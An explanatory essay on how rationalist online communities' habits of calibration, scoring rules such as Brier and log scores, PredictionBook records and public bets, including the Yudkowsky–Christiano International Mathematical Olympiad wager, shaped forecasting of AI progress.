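# How rationalist calibration culture and its online communities fed AI forecasting

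## Probabilities, calibration and the communities that practised it

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who study how to reason better. They gathered online, first on the group blog Overcoming Bias, then on the forum LessWrong and the blogs of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. From the late 2000s, many of them regularly attached probabilities to their beliefs, checked afterwards how often they had been right, and bet against each other in public. Some went on to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) would match people across most intellectual tasks, and whether the outcome would be bad.

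This culture may have supplied the people and habits of AI forecasting, and it may also have shaped the questions forecasters asked, but either could be true without the other. A forum could train excellent forecasters who then work on somebody else's questions, or it could set the questions while the forecasting skill came from elsewhere. The skill could plausibly have come from elsewhere, since weather forecasters, psychologists, economists and a US intelligence programme also worked on probability forecasts, some of them long before the blogs existed.

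### A short chronology

- 2006: Overcoming Bias opens in November, with most posts, according to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, coming from the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.
- 2009: Yudkowsky moves to a new community blog, LessWrong, which he stocks with his older posts.
- 2011: The Good Judgment Project, a research team around the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, enters a forecasting contest that a US intelligence agency sponsors.
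- 2015: Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright found Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts.
- 2017: A team under Oliver Habryka takes over LessWrong and relaunches it on new code.
- 2020s: Small groups such as Samotsvety, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project publish forecasts and trend studies of AI.

Neither the Good Judgment Project nor Metaculus began on a rationalist site. Two physicists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a former postdoc started Metaculus to test whether pooled guesses make reliable predictions, as Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* reported. It launched when LessWrong was near its least active. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the peak of activity in 2011–13 and the trough in 2016–17, after many core members had left for other projects or their own blogs. The dates alone therefore do not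 support the idea that one site led to the next.

The overlap in people began early. The *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, who had published a paper on prediction markets in 2004, among the blog's first contributors. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other technologies. The main subjects Metaculus lists include AI and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and shares many members with the rationalists.

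### Calibration

The habit these groups share has a simple test. Yudkowsky wrote in *Well-calibrated probabilities* that a set of probabilities is well calibrated if the things it assigns 70% happen around 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other probability. A single forecast cannot pass or fail this test, because a dry day is consistent with a 70% chance of rain. But if someone gives rain a 70% chance on a hundred days and it rains on only forty of them, the 70% was wrong.

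Most people are overconfident, according to LessWrong's guide to forecasting. Events they call 99% certain often happen much less frequently than that. The guide recommends calibration training, in which people answer a batch of factual questions, assign a probability to each answer, and compare those probabilities with how often they were right. PredictionBook, a website where users log predictions and later mark them right or wrong, applies the same idea to everyday life.

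Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau gave an early example of measuring calibration in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), using 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the forecaster had put the chance below 20%, and half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones fairly well but was badly calibrated. The highest probabilities were far too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

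A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell people little. Suppose it rains on three days in ten, and a forecaster who knows only that says "30%" every morning. Over the long run these forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. They lack what statisticians call sharpness, which is how tightly a forecast concentrates on particular outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, that means how close the forecast is to 0% or 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. Anyone can be sharp by claiming certainty on every question, but it is difficult to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

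Calibration is therefore a narrower achievement than expertise. A good record shows that a person can judge roughly how much they know on questions like those in the record, but they may still know little about AI. Forecasters also have no obvious base rate for an event that has never happened.

### Scoring a forecast

To compare forecasters one needs a number that takes in both qualities. The commonest is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take a forecast of 80%:

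- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is their average score over many questions. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by always saying 50%.

Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every score and makes the worst possible score 2. Some later research keeps that scale, so a score from one publication may need halving before it can be compared with one from another. On Brier's scale, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on the simpler scale). It rained on three of those ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the simpler scale). The constant forecast matched the frequency of rain exactly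 but scored much worse, because the real forecaster could tell which occasions were more likely to bring rain.

The other common measure is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same 80% forecast, it is ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Here higher is better, and zero is perfect. The two measures differ most at the extremes. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by only 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. The same move worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02 if the event does not happen. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

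Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they really hold. Some plausible scoring rules lack this property. One simple rule awards the probability placed on the correct outcome, so an 80% forecast scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus shows that this rule rewards exaggeration, using the question of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who gives the true probability, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80.

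Now take someone who believes an event has an 80% chance, and compare what they can expect from different statements.

| Stated probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Expected Brier | Log if it happens | Log if not | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.53 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
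| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.54 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.20 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.93 |

The honest row scores best on both measures, and algebra shows that it always will. Let *q* be the forecaster's real belief and *p* the stated probability. The expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the last term, which at 80% is the 0.16 in the table. The first term is the penalty for misstating the belief, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The expected log score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is also zero only when *p* equals *q*. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule "strictly proper" if, as with these two, only the honest forecast gets the best expected score.

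Brier wanted such a rule because weather forecasters were "playing the system", choosing forecasts for their effect on the verification score. The log score goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, so the rationalist sites did not invent proper scoring rules. By the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers were applying them in meteorology, economics and psychology.

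Scoring also has limits that matter for AI. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters answered the same questions, since easy questions improve anyone's score. Metaculus addresses this with a Peer score, which compares each forecast with the others on the same question.

A subtler problem affects questions like "Will this happen before 2030?", a form many AI forecasts take. Such a question can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the deadline. If scoring stopped on the day of a yes, a forecaster could gain an advantage by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. After an early yes, only the high forecasts would be scored, while after a no they would be averaged with many low ones. Metaculus therefore includes the days remaining after an early yes, giving each a score of zero.

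### Polls, tournaments and markets

A prediction poll asks people for probabilities and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. An ordinary opinion poll asks what people want or feel, and the replies usually can't be marked right or wrong. If one forecaster in a prediction poll says 40% and another says 10%, the organiser combines them, either with a plain average (25%) or with a formula that gives more weight to people with good records. Metaculus works this way, and its community prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones.

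In a prediction market people trade instead. A contract pays $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.30 implies a chance of about 30%. Anyone who thinks that is too low can buy, which pushes the price up. Nobody has to design a formula, but the market needs traders. In 2003 Hanson proposed an automated market maker that is always ready to trade, as a remedy for markets with little trading. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions in which his design was more accurate than a conventional market, especially on questions that attracted little trading.

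In a forecasting tournament, many people forecast the same questions and receive scores. Researchers often use "tournament" to mean a prediction poll, which is confusing because the intelligence agency's 2011–2015 tournament included both polls and markets.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls and had them forecast 261 events. Market prices beat the simple average of the poll forecasts. But polls of people working in teams did best once a statistical algorithm combined their answers, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Atanasov and colleagues later compared team polls with markets on Hanson's design and found the two statistically tied.

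Who took part made a large difference. Small crowds of "superforecasters", the top 2% of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters in each season, beat crowds three times their size in both formats. If that carries over to AI, it matters a good deal which communities the forecasters came from. It may not carry over completely, because the tournament's seasons lasted about nine months each, whereas many questions about AI stay open for years. LessWrong's guide says that forecasting "beyond 3 years is not good".

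Polls and markets both need questions that somebody can eventually settle. Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as too vague and instead offers a question about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Forecasters call this step operationalisation, and they call the written rules for settling a question its resolution criteria. The replacement can be scored, but it is a different question, because a country's freedom score can fall a long way without the country collapsing. LessWrong's guide similarly criticises forecasting sites for asking whether Vladimir Putin will leave power, when a policymaker would rather know how his leaving in a given period would change the risk of a rogue nuclear warhead.

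Any logged-in Metaculus user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the ones that go live. Questions on AI and effective altruism are among those that get priority.

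## LessWrong and PredictionBook: stating probabilities and checking them

Yudkowsky argued for keeping score of predictions in essays he wrote before LessWrong opened in 2009, and members continued to read them on the forum.

Yudkowsky's *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007) starts with the riddle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody can hear it. Two people who answer differently would still expect the same recording from a sound recorder left by the tree, so they disagree only about what "sound" means. In a second example, a student learns that a novelist (invented for the essay) is "retropositional" and can repeat this in a quiz without expecting anything in particular from the novels. Yudkowsky advises asking what any belief predicts or, better, what it rules out.

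The essay contains no probabilities and teaches something closer to operationalisation, because someone who knows what a belief rules out has nearly formed a question that can be settled. Readers used it this way. The organisers of a LessWrong meetup, *Making Beliefs Pay Rent*, called it one of Yudkowsky's most used lessons and had people name a belief and then say what it led them to expect. The pseudonymous analyst niplav opened *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, a study of some 90,000 forecasts, with the essay's closing lines.

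In *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky complains that people who say "98% certain" usually mean that they feel very sure, not that they would get about two in a hundred such answers wrong.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason for preferring the log score. He wanted a sequence of events to get the same total whether it is scored as one forecast or several. Suppose a light flashes red, green or blue. A forecaster gives green a 60% chance on the first flash and, if green comes up, gives blue a 25% chance on the second. If both happen, they can be scored as two forecasts or as a single 15% forecast (0.6 × 0.25) for green then blue. For the totals to match, the score must turn multiplication into addition, as the logarithm does: ln 0.6 + ln 0.25 = ln 0.15 ≈ −1.90.

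He was more careless with the squared-error score, which he mentioned only to set aside. His version uses only the probability assigned to the colour that came up. In *Question on math in "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation"*, a LessWrong reader correctly pointed out that this works for two colours but seems to fail for three. If the colours come up 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, honest bets score 0.600 on average, while bets of 61%, 36% and 3% score 0.613. Brier's original formula avoids the problem because it adds up the squared errors for every outcome.

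The essay shows why calibration is easier to improve than what Yudkowsky calls discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who knows nothing about ten yes-or-no questions can say 50% to each and be perfectly calibrated, but they give the true set of answers a probability of only 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. Someone who gives 90% to each of their ten chosen answers and gets eight right is overconfident, but they give the true set a higher probability, 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or 0.43%. Saying 80% each time would have raised it to 0.67%. Anyone who knows their record can replace 90% with 80%, but this correction won't increase the number of answers they get right.

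### Whether to invent numbers

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky warns against putting a percentage on everything.

Yudkowsky's example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the world. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks had put the chance of an error in the safety papers at 1 in 1,000 or more. If there was an error, the speaker put the chance that the collider would destroy the world at 1 in 1,000 or more as well. Multiplying the two gives a chance of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky agreed that the papers could be wrong, but he objected that the speaker had no numerical basis for either figure and that the figures made shaky reasoning seem more authoritative than it was. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. He would rather have debated whether to ban all physics experiments whose safety arguments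 might contain a mistake.

He admitted this left him inconsistent. A lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have worried him much more than the collider did. Yet he doubted he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once.

Hanson disagreed in the comments, writing that most reasoning about social matters doesn't start from numbers, so Yudkowsky's rule would stop him giving numbers to most of what he reasoned about. He preferred to make up a number and revise it at the slightest sign that it fitted badly with his other numbers. He saw the main danger as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to one's starting figure. Another commenter replied that if anchoring is such a problem, that is a reason not to make up the number.

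Scott Alexander argued at more length for using made-up numbers on his blog Slate Star Codex. He describes a class on probability in which a student refuses to say how likely a computer is to break down in a given month, because any figure would be made up. Alexander answers that a listener can learn even from a made-up 5% that breakdowns are unlikely. If the true figure is 20%, the listener is still better off than with no figure.

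That rebuts only the view that numbers are worthless. Alexander uses a well-known problem about breast cancer screening to answer the stronger objection that ordinary judgement does better without them. In the usual version, 1% of women screened have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors guess that a woman who tests positive has about an 80% chance of cancer. But of 1,000 women, 8 will have cancer and test positive, and about 95 will be healthy and test positive, so the real chance is 8 in 103, or 7.8%.

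Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the cancer is and guesses 3%. The same arithmetic then gives about 20%, which is well off the right answer but much closer than 80%, so guessing a number still helped.

Some of Alexander's readers were not persuaded. One wrote that saying a computer has "a fairly small chance" of failing shows that the speaker hasn't looked into it, while "0.05" sounds like a figure from a technical manual. Alexander agreed that people should label invented numbers as invented. Another reader warned that multiplying ten or twenty guesses may compound the errors until the result is worse than a direct hunch. A third wanted anyone who invents numbers to vary them and see whether the conclusion changes.

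That last test explains much of the disagreement. The screening example passes because any sensible guess at how common the cancer is gives an answer well below 80%. The collider example fails because changing both guesses from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, which is no less justified, lowers the estimated risk from one in a million to one in ten billion.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, notes in Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* that the theorems of probability only require people to act as if they had probabilities, which they can do without writing any down. Whether writing them down improves judgement is an empirical question, and critics doubt that it does. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, complained that people say "priors" when they mean assumptions, and feel scientific for doing so. Arachne's *Number and numbness*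 goes further and treats the rationalists' love of figures as part of an insular and reactionary politics. The complaint about false objectivity is strongest where nobody later checks the probabilities against what happened.

### Alexander's yearly predictions

From 2014, Alexander published a list of predictions each year, with a probability for each, and graded himself when the year was over. He said his aim was to calibrate his sense of how much he knew (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2021), and he did not present himself as an expert on the topics. The habit drew admiration outside the community, including on the economics blog Econlib (2017).

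To grade a list, he first restates every prediction below 50% as its opposite, so that a 10% chance of something happening becomes a 90% chance of it not happening. Then he counts how many predictions in each probability group came true. The counts below come from Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, and the last column combines the two years.

| Stated probability | Right in 2020 | Right in 2021 | Both years |
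|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| 70% | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 74% |
| 80% | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 76% |
| 90% | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 87% |

That is a decent record, but the groups are small. With 22 independent predictions at 80%, luck alone will often move the result by eight or nine percentage points.

Alexander's predictions weren't independent. He traced most of his 2020 mistakes to two errors. He expected Covid lockdowns to end much sooner than they did, and he failed to foresee a dispute with the *New York Times* and its aftermath. A wrong guess about lockdown could make his forecasts about work, travel and a regular games night wrong too, so a list of a hundred predictions contains far fewer than a hundred separate tests. He had been 4% underconfident in 2019 and was about 10% overconfident in 2020, and he wondered whether a well-calibrated person should look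 slightly underconfident in normal years and badly overconfident in strange ones. The idea is reasonable, but checking it would take decades of yearly lists.

In 2021 Alexander's calibration was good except on predictions he made with 60% confidence. But when another LessWrong member compared his forecasts with those of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and with prediction markets, the markets scored best and Alexander scored worst. Mowshowitz had the advantage of seeing Alexander's numbers before making his own forecasts.

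Very little of this was about AI. The two lists cover elections, the pandemic, share prices, rockets, Alexander's blog and his friends' relationships. None of his unredacted predictions is about what AI systems would be able to do. The closest are three predictions in the 2021 list about where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, might move its offices.

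### PredictionBook and its users

PredictionBook gave anyone a place to record predictions and check them later. Tricycle Developments, the company that hosted LessWrong, built it, and niplav dates the first release to 2008. Yudkowsky (2009) announced it on LessWrong on 14 October in *Track your calibration*. He expected users to have trouble thinking of good short-term predictions and continuing when the results were discouraging, "as they probably will be". He hoped that rationalists would challenge each other to put predictions on record. His colleague Michael Vassar had recently beaten him at predicting attendance at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

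A PredictionBook user typed in a statement, the date by which the answer should be known, and a percentage. Other users could add their own percentages and short comments. After that date, anyone could mark the statement right or wrong, even someone who had made no forecast on it. The site then plotted each user's stated confidence against how often they had been right. It did not require the kind of resolution criteria that Metaculus later did, so users could add predictions quickly, but it was sometimes hard to tell afterwards what a prediction had meant.

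The early site was slow and confusing. Some people pressed "right" to submit a forecast, which marked the prediction as settled when it still had years to run. Entering "2029" as the date could produce a prediction due in two hours. For a time the site displayed a 1% estimate as "99% against", and some users got the figure backwards, so old records contain 99% where the forecaster meant 1%.

PredictionBook's main user was Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who also became its unofficial caretaker. Gwern corrected due dates, hid predictions that nobody had judged, and copied in open bets from Long Bets, a site for long-term public wagers. In *Get paid to train your rationality*, a 2011 LessWrong thread about joining the Good Judgment Project, Gwern explained why the developers had stopped adding features, citing traffic figures they had shared. LessWrong had about 140,000 unique visitors in the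 previous 30 days, while four people, including Gwern, had visited PredictionBook more than ten times that month.

Another user in that thread called PredictionBook "quite possibly the least well executed idea out there" and asked for tags to filter out predictions about strangers' private lives. Gwern doubted that tags would help much, since other prediction sites had sorted their questions into categories without a surge of visitors. Gwern thought few people used the site because most aren't very interested in finding out how often they are wrong, and because the benefits take years to arrive. This explanation fits the usage figures better than the bad buttons do. LessWrong's members had read the essays, and their own hosts gave them a free tool, but hardly any of them used it regularly.

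More people tried it over the following decade. Dillon (2021) collected 47,548 predictions by 1,846 users in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, also published by Rethink Priorities. Nearly two-thirds of the users had made fewer than five predictions. The 76 people with more than 100 predictions each made 68% of the total, and one of them made 4,301.

| Predictions per user | Users | Brier score | Overconfidence | Brier score after correction |
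|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 | 47.8% | 0.220 |
| 2–4 | 545 | 0.228 | 38.8% | 0.209 |
| 5–10 | 258 | 0.212 | 31.2% | 0.199 |
| 11–25 | 182 | 0.190 | 22.2% | 0.184 |
| 26–100 | 170 | 0.167 | 11.2% | 0.165 |
| Over 100 | 76 | 0.153 | 5.6% | 0.152 |

"Overconfidence" here is how far a group's forecasts would have to move towards 50% to get its best possible Brier score. For people who made a single prediction, it is 47.8%, so a forecast of 90% would become about 71%. The last column gives the Brier score after that adjustment.

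The people in the table who made hundreds of predictions may have been better from the start, or may have stayed because they were doing well, rather than improving with practice. Dillon tested for improvement by comparing the first 50 and last 50 predictions of everyone with more than 100, and found none in accuracy or overconfidence, though these users may have moved on to harder questions. niplav, commenting on the study, thought 100 predictions were too few, because people learn only from the ones that have been settled. Some of the newcomers' overconfidence may also be an artefact of the site, since anyone who entered 99% when they meant 1% and never returned would look very overconfident.

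Correcting for overconfidence closes only about a quarter of the gap between the one-time users and the veterans. Most of the veterans' advantage was what Yudkowsky calls discrimination. They either knew more about their questions or chose questions they knew more about.

### What the AI predictions could teach

PredictionBook also held claims about AI, some of them reaching about a century ahead. Commenters on the launch post brought these up while arguing about whether calibration in one subject carries over to another. One user would not trust anybody's calibration in one field on evidence from another. Gwern saw no reason why it shouldn't carry over, since a forecaster who knows little about a subject only has to recognise this and stay closer to 50%. By then Gwern had registered more than 1,100 predictions, at least 240 of which had been judged, and had not noticed calibration varying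 by subject.

Another commenter replied that Gwern could hardly have noticed it for AI. By the commenter's count, Gwern had made forecasts on 12 AI claims, and almost no claims in that field had reached their deadlines. The claims were also strongly correlated, as with general AI by 2018 and general AI by 2030.

A forecaster might give a 10% chance to each of twelve claims that all depend on the same breakthrough. If the claims were independent, about one should come true. Because they share an outcome, there is instead a 90% chance that none comes true and a 10% chance that all do. The calibration graph will show either 0% or 100%, so the forecaster will look badly calibrated even if 10% was exactly right. The twelve forecasts provide about as much evidence of calibration as one. Alexander had the same problem with lockdown in 2020, but he could expect a more ordinary year to follow.

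The rest of the site's record is also of little help in judging such claims. Only 3% of the predictions in Dillon's data looked more than five years ahead. Those had a better Brier score than predictions under a year, 0.140 against 0.162, but niplav found that among forecasts on the same question, accuracy improved as the date came closer. The most likely explanation is that users had picked easier questions for the distant future.

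Dillon did find that users overestimated how often the events they asked about would happen, especially in longer-range predictions. Dillon suggests that people are reluctant to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years in which to happen. This bias could matter for AI timelines, since "General AI by 2030" fits that description. But Dillon did not analyse AI questions separately, so the bias there could be larger, smaller or absent.

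### Trivia games and Fatebook

Trivia questions let people test their calibration without waiting for events to settle their predictions. In the Credence Calibration Game, which the mathematician Andrew Critch hosts on his website, players find out at once whether they were right. By 2018, calibration practice had spread well beyond LessWrong. Open Philanthropy released a training app on the same principle that year, and had a practical use for calibration because its staff made forecasts as part of their grant-making. According to LessWrong's list of tools under *Calibration*, the app also runs on the sites of Clearer Thinking, which makes online courses in reasoning, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists.

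An evening of trivia can supply more settled answers than a year on PredictionBook, but it is less clear how much this helps with real forecasts. Such practice mainly corrects overconfidence, and in Dillon's data even a perfect correction for the group would have improved the one-time users' score only from 0.245 to 0.220. One PredictionBook user with notably good calibration said they achieved it on unfamiliar topics by copying other people's estimates and moving them towards 50%, because most people are overconfident. This method improves calibration without adding any knowledge of the subject.

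Dillon cites Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* for some evidence that forecasting skill carries across topics. The Good Judgment Project also found that a short course improved its volunteers' accuracy, but the course taught much more than calibration. Neither result shows that trivia practice would help someone forecast AI. Trivia questions are mostly independent, so getting one wrong doesn't make a player more likely to get the others wrong. A player can therefore get very good at trivia without encountering the correlated errors that hurt Alexander's 2020 predictions.

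Fatebook, released in 2023, returned to real predictions and removed many of PredictionBook's annoyances. A user types a prediction and presses enter. The site picks up the date from the wording where it can, and later sends an email reminding the user to record the answer as yes, no or ambiguous. It calculates Brier scores and draws a calibration chart. PredictionBook users can import their old records, and PredictionBook's calibration game, now read-only, directs visitors to Fatebook.

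Fatebook's predictions are private unless the user shares them. That should help people who are embarrassed to be wrong in front of others, and one LessWrong member had given this reason for staying off PredictionBook. It also prevents outsiders from checking what a Fatebook user thought about AI, whereas they can still check most of what PredictionBook's users wrote.

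## Public bets on AI: the Yudkowsky–Christiano wager and others

Someone who loses a public bet has to pay, and at least one other person will remember the loss, whereas a bad forecast recorded on Fatebook can be kept private.

In 2012 the public editor of the *New York Times* criticised the election forecaster Nate Silver for offering a bet that his presidential forecast was right. In *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that the paper should instead require its pundits to bet. He wanted it to stake part of Silver's salary at the odds Silver's model implied. The paper would choose a side at random and tell Silver which only after the election, so he would care about being accurate and not about who won.

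Suppose the bet is one contract that pays $1 if the candidate wins, and Silver buys or sells it at his model's price, with the side chosen at random. His average gain is then zero whatever price he names. But the variance of his winnings equals his expected Brier score, so if he dislikes risk he does best by stating his real belief.

Two people who bet must also agree on what would count as being wrong, and refining their claims until they agree often takes most of the effort. Tabarrok's colleague Bryan Caplan wrote a "Bettor's Oath": "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." Metaculus quoted the oath when it turned Caplan's wagers into a series of questions.

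Tabarrok's co-blogger Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas, and said that people's investment portfolios were their real bets. Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners object, and that a portfolio bundles many questions together. When Cowen later suspected the bettors of enjoying other people's comeuppance, Caplan replied on Econlib (2013) that his oath forbids shaming the loser.

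### Looking for a disagreement

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, both expected AI to transform the world but disagreed about how much warning people would get.

Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so a four-year doubling would be easy to notice and would give people time to test weaker systems and governments time to react. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance could arrive with little economic change beforehand, in which case the safety work would have to be ready in advance. He compared such an advance to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not. Christiano gave a sudden transition about a one-in-three chance.

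It was hard to find a bet because both views predict roughly the same world until shortly before the end. In a 2021 discussion, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then an AI forecaster at Open Philanthropy, spent hours looking for one. Christiano, irritated by the suggestion that people like him keep being surprised by reality, offered to bet on whatever Yudkowsky wanted. Cotra suggested taking a basket of AI performance measures and betting on how many would break their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted this would work, because he and Christiano would both look up the trends and bet on them continuing, and each would see their continuing as support for his own view.

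Yudkowsky could name events that would support Christiano's view, such as a $10 trillion training run or ordinary programmers earning $20 million a year. But that view didn't require either to happen soon, so Christiano couldn't lose a bet on them in any reasonable time.

They came closer with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but took it no further. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year in world output. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end came within five years and 65% if it took longer.

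Yudkowsky and Christiano finally differed on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school pupils attempt six very hard problems over two days. Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky said his probability was at least 16%. Christiano started at 4%, then went up to 8% after he looked through ten years of problems and noticed how often four correct answers out of six were enough for gold. He kept 4% as his probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

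Christiano set out the terms three months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits, and it could succeed in any year from 2022 to 2025. No money was at stake, only what Christiano called "epistemic credit". He invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, and later said he was treating the prediction as a flat 16%.

### What a gold medal was worth

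OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. It had been somewhat unclear whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year, which Christiano discussed on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

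So Yudkowsky won. He had given this outcome a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8%, so by Bayes' rule it doubles the odds that Yudkowsky has the better picture of AI. A reader who had thought that 50% likely would move to 67%, and one who had started at 20% would move to 33%.

If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour. Christiano described the stakes in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit, and Christiano about an eighth of a bit. It would take seven independent wins like Yudkowsky's to push the odds past a hundred to one.

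Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, as had most forecasters in a 2022 tournament that asked about the same milestone. Yudkowsky's log score is −1.83 and Christiano's is −2.53, while a guess of 50% would have scored −0.69. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%. Another thought most people working in deep learning would go above Yudkowsky's 16%. If that was right, many people with no theory of sudden progress would have beaten Yudkowsky, so it is difficult to credit the theory for his win.

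Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. But he called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and about extrapolating trends, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. When a commenter objected that even a doubling was too much given that each side had thought about the question for only a few hours, he agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

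The medal's arrival doesn't look especially sudden either. Google DeepMind had announced a silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before the gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. By that account, the gold depended a good deal on the choice of problems. Because the systems failed to solve the sixth problem, the 2025 contest also did not count against Christiano's 4% forecast.

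### Benchmarks, midterms and a market crash

In April 2022 a forum post put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both went on to work at Epoch AI, thought this strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen in time. The list included:

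- a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams;
- a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad;
- a training run using hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent;
- a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away.

The odds were even for a deadline at the start of 2026. For 2030, a taker had to risk $3 to win $1.

Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. Barnett decided that the bet had been bad even for someone who expected AGI to take decades, because anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen that the predictions were poor.

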